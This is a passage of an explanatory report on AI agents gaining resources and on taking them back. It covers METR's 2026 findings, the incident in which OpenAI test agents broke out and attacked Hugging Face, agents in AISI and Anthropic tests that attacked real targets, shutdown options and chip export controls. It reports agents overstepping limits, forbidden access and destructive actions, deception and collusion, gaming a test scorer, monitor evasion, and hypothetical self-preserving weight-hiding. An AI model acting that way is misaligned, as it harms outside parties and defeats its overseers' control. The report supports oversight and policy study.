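AI developers have handed more work to agents than their customers have. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026. Each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. At that volume, even engineers who only review code cannot give each line the attention it would have received in 2024.

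In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR, the nonprofit that had earlier analysed rogue replication, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supervise such agents, focusing on the companies' most capable internal models. According to Meyers (2026), in *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, none of the companies could veto METR's conclusions. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they plausibly had the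 ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

METR found that agents usually had about the same access as the employee who started them. It saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on permissions or require human review, although one gave its agents separate logins with tailored access. In a related survey of people who work with leading agents, about 40% said they let agents run any command for low-stakes work. An agent's access depends on the machine and account it uses, so even during a low-stakes task it may be able to reach something important.

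Anthropic's examples show how much access agents can have. During one long session inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check caught it. Another agent, which only needed to read billing records, tried to set up a role with full administrative control.

Developers restrict access to their most valuable asset, the model weights, more tightly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), two people have to approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta was not known to have one. An agent that inherits one employee's permissions therefore cannot copy the weights at Anthropic or OpenAI unless it persuades or deceives a second person.

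METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks and told him to imagine he was a malicious Claude. Rein concluded that an agent could probably start a small, unwatched operation with enough compute to run about one copy of a leading model. He expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. Agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid notice, and the best internal models scored near chance at judging which strategies for evading the monitors were effective.

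METR also catalogued 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents, and more than half involved both overstepping limits and deception. Routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but the agents did not attack the monitoring itself in any of them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaigning newsletter Secure AI Now, stresses that these agents work on the research and infrastructure that will produce more powerful models. It also acknowledges METR's finding that current agents could not take over directly.

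### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after METR's report, agents at OpenAI went well beyond what the company had allowed. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, using 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, so that OpenAI could measure their full ability, and they could obtain software from an internal package service. Some also had far more compute for reasoning than OpenAI's products offer. The models did not have permission to use the internet or to communicate with agents working on other exercises.

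The agents did both by exploiting flaws in the package service. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

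Most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The agents were not looking for the answers to the exercises, because within hours they had found a way to work those out without solving anything. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents.

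Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. When the package service failed in early July, the staff who repaired it did not understand what those observations meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

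Outsiders have not been able to check that estimate. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated independently and without payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. The evidence about the agents' conduct is therefore fairly strong, but the account of which safeguards were in place, and what would have stopped the attack, comes from OpenAI. Forlini adds that the company has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

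### Internet access by design and by mistake

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed the internet to download tools, and that the institute wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the models. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 19 in total.

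In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI ended the tests within an hour of discovering the activity, which had begun three days earlier, and found no resulting harm. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment, because they already had the access they used.

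The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It also notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power. Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from such publicity, but AISI reported the incident and blamed some of its own choices, so it would not obviously gain.

Anthropic (2026) describes four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models' instructions stated that there was no internet connection. Claude models gained access to real companies' systems in seven runs. One model copied user data from a company in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

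Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between access that somebody gave by mistake and access that AISI gave on purpose. The table adds OpenAI's case, in which the agents took access themselves.

| Test | Internet access | What else people had granted | What the agents took or tried to take | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld | Reduced safeguards, a package service and very large reasoning budgets | A way to communicate, internet access, and control of servers at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Loss of limited private data, and a long clean-up at both companies |
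| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Safeguards against hacking switched off | Access to outside companies' systems | Copied user data, deleted records and a malicious package on 15 systems |
| AISI | Given on purpose | Developers' filters switched off | False identities and approval for malicious code | None found |

### Were these agents "rogue"?

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. Some evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said its models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, in which the models had been told to hack something.

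Some agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had asked them to and OpenAI had cut off the internet. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning before carrying on. Other agents that read the same message board declined to take part, so the instructions did not make the attack inevitable.

Anthropic's later analysis also casts doubt on the idea that the models merely misunderstood their situation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this belief as the explanation. It then reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. AISI found something similar in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in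 October 2026, where telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

The agents were pursuing goals that people had given them, but they used methods that people had not allowed. Calling an agent "rogue" can make an incident sound like one the company could not have prevented.

### Decisions that became habits

Most of these permissions were sensible when first given. Testers have to relax a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for a criminal, and agents that stop to ask about every file are barely useful. The permissions became a problem when the agents changed and nobody reconsidered them. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now wants staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by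 default.

OpenAI had a similar lapse. It had built monitors for its training runs and for most of its staff's coding agents, but had not extended them to the tests in which its models were most likely to do damage. Users do the same on a small scale when they click "don't ask again" after looking at one command, because their approval then applies to many later commands that they never see.

Sotala's five motives for freeing an AI all assume that someone chooses to free it. In most of these cases, nobody meant to give an agent dangerous freedom, and in Anthropic's tests nobody knew there was an internet connection. Estimates of how many people would knowingly release a dangerous AI therefore understate how likely such an AI is to get the resources it needs.

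Some decisions to give agents more freedom are still deliberate. Anthropic tested auto mode for months, compared it with the alternative and published its reasons before changing the default. It had an interest in the result, and competitors that offer longer uninterrupted work add to the pressure to give agents more freedom, but a company that measures the effects can at least find out if it was wrong.

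### Did more freedom lead to more harm?

OpenAI suffered the worst breach despite withholding internet access, and AISI found no harm after giving it freely. Withholding access may still help, because OpenAI had connected its agents to a service that was itself connected to the internet, so the separation was weaker than it looked. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The tests also differed in the models, the number of agents and the compute available, any of which could explain the different results.

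Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is the best evidence that the way people set up an agent greatly affects what it does, although it too comes only from OpenAI. It is evidence about safeguards and instructions more than about resources, because the drop did not come from taking away the model's chips.

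The evidence on compute is suggestive but weaker. OpenAI says that agents with enormous reasoning budgets drove most of the activity, and that some of them tried riskier strategies as they used more compute. According to Greenblatt, one agent passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised much of the cheating. But difficult tasks also lead agents to use more compute. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Having an impossible task may have mattered as much as having a large budget, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two.

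How often an agent acts without authorisation also depends heavily on the model. All of AISI's runs had internet access, but Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The difference is large, although the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident in simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training evidently makes it less dangerous to give an agent the same access, but 30% is far too high for anyone to rely on training alone.

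These rates come from tests that told a model to hack something, often with its protections off. They should be far lower in ordinary use. Even among roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, its first search found only six runs with serious unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found one further incident, which Anthropic had already identified, and no others as severe. But Anthropic's users and customers run agents on an enormous scale, and at a company with a million sessions a day, one run in 23,500 would mean about 43 such runs a day.

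eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that after the AISI incident, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and withheld its next model from the institute's pre-release testing. This removed one opportunity for an agent to do damage, but also an independent check on what the model could do before customers received it.

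## Can the resources be taken back?

People can take back most of what they give an AI, often quickly. When the UK's AI Security Institute discovered in July 2026 that agents in its tests were attacking real targets, it ended the tests within an hour. "Just unplug it" is a good reply in cases like that, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that shutdown is often a practical safeguard. But the paper adds that shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard.

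The institute's agents had been active for three days before anyone noticed. In Air and colleagues' experiment, copies of an agent made three hops between countries in under three hours. At that pace, they would make about 80 hops in three days. Real machines are better defended, so this is not a forecast, but the delay before anyone notices matters more than the time it takes to unplug the machines. Unplugging an AI also does not undo what it has already done. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package from the 15 systems that had already installed it.

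### Who can withdraw each grant

The times in this table are rough estimates, starting when somebody decides to act.

| Grant | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running process | Whoever controls the machine | Seconds | Loses unfinished work. Anyone with the weights can start the model again |
| An account or permission | The user who connected it, or the provider | Minutes | Does not recall sent emails or copied data |
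| Money in a bank | The account holder, the bank or a court | Minutes to days | Past payments may be hard to recover |
| Cryptocurrency | Whoever has the key | Minutes, or never if only the AI has the key | Nobody can reverse past payments |
| Rented servers | The paying customer or the hosting company | Minutes | The AI may be able to rent elsewhere |
| Privately owned chips | The owner, or police with a warrant | Minutes for the owner, days to months for the police | Police have to find the chips, possibly in a country that will not help |
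| A copy of the weights | Each person who has a copy | Seconds for one copy | Nobody can be sure of reaching every copy |

An AI that has several of these resources can use one to replace another. If a hosting company closes an agent's server, the agent can rent a new one if it has a funded wallet. An agent with no money stops when its current lease runs out. Cutting off the money first does more lasting damage, although closing the server is quicker.

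The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze them in any wallet, so an agent may still depend on a company even if its wallet key exists only on sealed hardware. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

One person is enough to supply an AI with resources, but everyone supplying it must stop before it loses them all. Suppose ten people each run a copy, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to switch it off. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The authorities can threaten those who refuse, and threats should work on most of the people who host the AI, for as long as it needs hosts. However, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy, because deterrence only works on an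 adversary that changes its behaviour to avoid punishment.

### Why weights are the hardest to recover

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI development, even if they decided they had to. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. Those five are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, the release of a model that can run autonomously, more efficient training methods, and entirely new approaches to AI. All five involve information, which people can copy and cannot easily unlearn. He rates the spread of chips, which are physical objects, as difficult to reverse.

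Copies of a model's weights exist in many places before anyone releases them, because training puts many instances of the weights on different hardware and developers save further copies, called checkpoints. Someone might also extract the weights by a side-channel attack, which infers what a chip is processing from physical clues such as its power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. Even a tamper-proof log showing the deletion of every recorded copy would not prove that no other copy existed, and Peter Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

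Searching for every copy of a model is unreliable when there are many copies. If a model exists in 100 places and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they find all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They would also have no way of knowing whether they had missed any.

But proving that a model is gone is harder than deleting it. A developer that deletes every copy has removed the danger, even if nobody else can confirm it. Peter Barnett needs proof because he has rival states in mind, which will not give up their models unless they are confident that their rivals have done the same. He accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less assurance. If a single company regrets training a model and has kept it secure, deletion may well be enough.

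His case is stronger for a released model. Thousands of people may have downloaded it, and governments would have to watch every group of chips large enough to run it, which could be as small as a single server. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop further sharing, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had already passed the weights on.

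The ratings are the own judgements of Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of more advanced AI. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that does no serious harm itself but that someone could modify to help build one that does. Many people would not call such a model catastrophic. But his point about copies does not depend on the definition, because copies of a harmless file are just as hard to take back.

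### What a lost copy can do

A copy of the weights that nobody can take back does nothing until someone runs it, and running it requires chips, power and a steady source of money. The copy may also fall behind newer models. A model that was excellent at hacking when it leaked will later face software that newer models have helped repair and security teams that use those models.

That is less reassuring for harms that don't depend on outpacing a defender. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, its explanation remains just as useful after a better model appears. Chips also get cheaper, so each year more people can afford to run the same model, and they can train it further.

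Whether the copy can be shut down also depends on where it runs. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Peter Barnett co-wrote, shutting down an AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but it is unclear whether shutting down one that has spread widely over personal computers is technically feasible.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an AI built for cyberwarfare splits its weights among many hijacked machines. When defenders clean one machine, the others put a replacement piece somewhere else. Defenders would have to find every fragment to be certain they had succeeded, and with billions of vulnerable devices online, they might never be certain.

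The same paper acknowledges that running a model this way is difficult, and arithmetic shows why. If the weights take up one terabyte and each computer can hold 10 gigabytes of them, the model needs at least 100 computers. It produces text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and every token has to pass through all 100 machines in order. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines, each token takes five seconds, and a 1,000-word answer takes nearly two hours. The network could work on many answers at once, and a smaller model would need fewer machines. Still, an AI spread out like this could survive much more easily than it could act quickly.

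### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a paper for the US research organisation RAND. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world.

One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse from one warhead is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 warheads. Even then the damage is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, but people depend on it too. Other nuclear powers might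 also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. The US government could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that data takes, but many of these companies are abroad. It could more plausibly shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could avoid needing them by storing the addresses. Cutting the main undersea cables and disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect, could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would carry some of the rest. None of these steps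 would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes it. He thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. A hunter could run on whole data centres, while its target would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter might need the same degree of independence that people regretted giving the first AI.

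Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, which makes prevention more important. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably work better where the targets are known. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread everywhere, and is a strong reason to act while the AI is still on machines that someone can find.

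### Preparing to act early

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked at that earlier stage in a separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found that AI companies' safety policies set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

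They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should prepare fast, flexible containment measures, write down who must be told about a problem and when, and rehearse these plans regularly. Governments should consider making incident reporting compulsory, and should protect employees who raise concerns, track compute and help secure model weights. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach support the emphasis on rehearsal and reporting.

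RAND has also rehearsed the decision at the level of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real advisers would first have to establish whether AI agents or a foreign government was responsible, since a mistake could lead the US to retaliate against an innocent country.

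Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible responses by how much disruption they would cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next level is shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network. The most extreme response is shutting off power and industrial production. He would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control altogether, because it could deprive billions of people of medicine, food and water.

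For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They should disconnect the AI if they themselves fail. Governments and companies could install them now with little political difficulty, but a false alarm is tolerable only if the shutdown is small and easy to reverse.

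Taking resources back from an AI that resists shutdown requires more patience. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing such an AI from removing it, because the danger returns if people restore the network while copies survive. He imagines an AI that hides its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model once the emergency measures end. Nobody has observed an AI doing this, and a model would run very slowly on those devices. But as long as such a copy might exist, it is hard to know when to end the emergency measures.

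### When too much depends on the AI

People may leave an AI on because they depend on it, even if its off switch works. Anthropic could stop using Claude to write its software today, but it relies on Claude for nearly all of its code. Armies, hospitals and households that come to rely on AI would face the same problem, and some of them could not wait for a replacement.

Suppose a shutdown would cost C and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost L. If *p* is the probability that the disaster would otherwise happen, the shutdown is worth its cost when

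p > C ÷ L

If shutting down an AI would cost $1 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion, a shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. If growing dependence on the AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $50 billion, the chance must exceed 50%. People who rely heavily on an AI will therefore reasonably wait for much stronger evidence, and the AI may spread while they wait. Gruetzemacher proposes lowering the cost of a shutdown in advance, for example with backup power and reserves of food and medicine, so that leaders are more willing to order one when it is needed.

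Dependence on AI can also destroy people's ability to do the work without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human skill as something that grows with practice and decays as people delegate more of their work to AI. In the model, any remaining skill grows again if people stop delegating, but when almost none is left, people relearn so slowly that taking the AI away does not bring it back. If skill recovers along a standard S-shaped curve, starting at 50% a year, it takes about four years to get from 10% of full skill back to half, and about nine years from 1%. A society that kept some trained people could recover, but not fast enough to help in an emergency.

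*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions would find it too expensive to rebuild their human expertise. It does not estimate where the threshold lies. It also warns that a formal process for appealing an AI's decisions can make things worse if appeals almost never succeed, because the process makes it look safe to delegate more.

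Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why people might lose the power to decide as well as the skill to cope. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. That need weakens as AI takes over those roles. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. People who want to switch the systems off then have little influence compared with those who profit from leaving them on. This can happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone.

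Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out resistance. It includes feedback that strengthens the trend but none that weakens it, although people usually notice when a technology is changing their lives and organise against it if they dislike the change. He borrows historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks the trend could branch, stall or reverse.

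This makes an unopposed slide less likely, but the opposition could still lose. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in and emotional attachment, which both make a system harder to switch off. Peter Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse, and notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that the most convincing versions of the story need either misaligned AI or a small group of people who gather power for themselves. It adds that the second is a known danger in its own right. If that is correct, the people who could still turn the systems off would be the ones who benefit most from them. For everyone else, the AI would be about as hard to stop as in Kulveit and colleagues' version.

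### Warning levels

Peter Barnett thinks there may be no clear sign that a point of no return is near, and that people may recognise it only after they have passed it. He therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for better evidence. To provide such evidence, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and a gradual drift in behaviour. The evidence for these indicators determines a warning level.

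| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

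The institute says that all seven indicators have already appeared in real use as well as in research, which implies at least level 2. The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to classify. The attack on Hugging Face started in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4. A government that wanted to tie emergency powers to these levels would have to decide in advance how to classify such cases. It would also have to act well before level 5, because by definition few options for containment remain at that level.

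Another gap in the scale is that it leaves out resources people give willingly. It counts an AI that acquires resources without authorisation, but an AI has authorisation when an owner hands over a server, a bank account or full control of a company. The AI could therefore become much harder to stop while the warning level stayed the same.

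## Would controls on chips, data centres and power prevent it?

Controls on hardware could prevent some large transfers of computing power to an AI, but those in force in December 2026 would not stop someone from giving it a single server. Most are designed either to monitor the thousands of chips used to train a leading model or to keep such chips away from China. Running an already trained model takes far fewer chips, which people in most countries can legally buy or rent.

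### Why regulators start with chips

Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they use so much power and such large buildings. Sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips. Regulators can measure compute by counting operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, and can write the number into law.

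Very few firms can make the chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. With these firms' cooperation, governments could count nearly every new AI chip and, in an emergency, stop production.

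The chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million, enough to fill 420,000 eight-chip servers, to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Its search for large sites had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

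### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. This reduces the number of people in China who could give an AI a large amount of compute, but a donor in California or London can still buy the same chips without a licence.

Until recently, US export controls also did little to restrict renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in another country and use them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre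 company, is suspected of selling this kind of access. Members of Congress had tried to bring remote access under export-control law with a bill called the Remote Access Security Act.

On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on remote access to advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the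 exporter reports the sale.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the performance of linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large system across several buildings. The rule also scraps an unenforced regulation from January 2025, including its export classification for model weights.

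Export controls on chips are meant to keep rival states from training and running models for weapons, spying and cyberattacks. They place almost no limits on how much freedom a company gives an AI running on chips it obtained legally.

Congress may soon tighten the controls further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill includes language from three earlier bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the previous generation case by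 case, and Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The chip measures therefore have a good chance of becoming law.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide one that follows chips from the factory to the final user. A register alone would not stop a gift to an AI, but if someone used a chip illegally, the authorities would know where to look. It would have to be very complete, because even if it covered 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, the missing 20,200 would fill about 2,500 servers.

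Owners can give false information for a register, so it needs checks. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department may choose among several mechanisms, including a "periodic" inspection. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical and seems right.

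The bill's most demanding mechanism is a signal from the chip that reveals its location. The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

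In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that could be ready within about a year. They call a method "novel" if the technology exists but nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

| Check | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor follows a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Relatively established | Low |
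| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and compares serial numbers | Established | High |
| Video inspection | An inspector looks round the data centre remotely | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner must send back particular chips at short notice | Novel | High |
| Response delay | Trusted servers time how long the chip takes to answer | Novel | High |

The last method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip licensed for Singapore but located in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in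 Singapore. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another machine could answer for it. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Random requests are much better at detecting large-scale smuggling than small thefts. If a company has 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 5% of them, an inspector who asks for 50 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of including at least one missing chip. If the company has sold only eight, the chance is about 4%.

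Even an in-person inspection can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a facility with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors check that the machines work.

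All these methods check where a chip is, so none would detect a donor who leaves a server in its approved location and lets an AI use it.

### Checks on who rents compute

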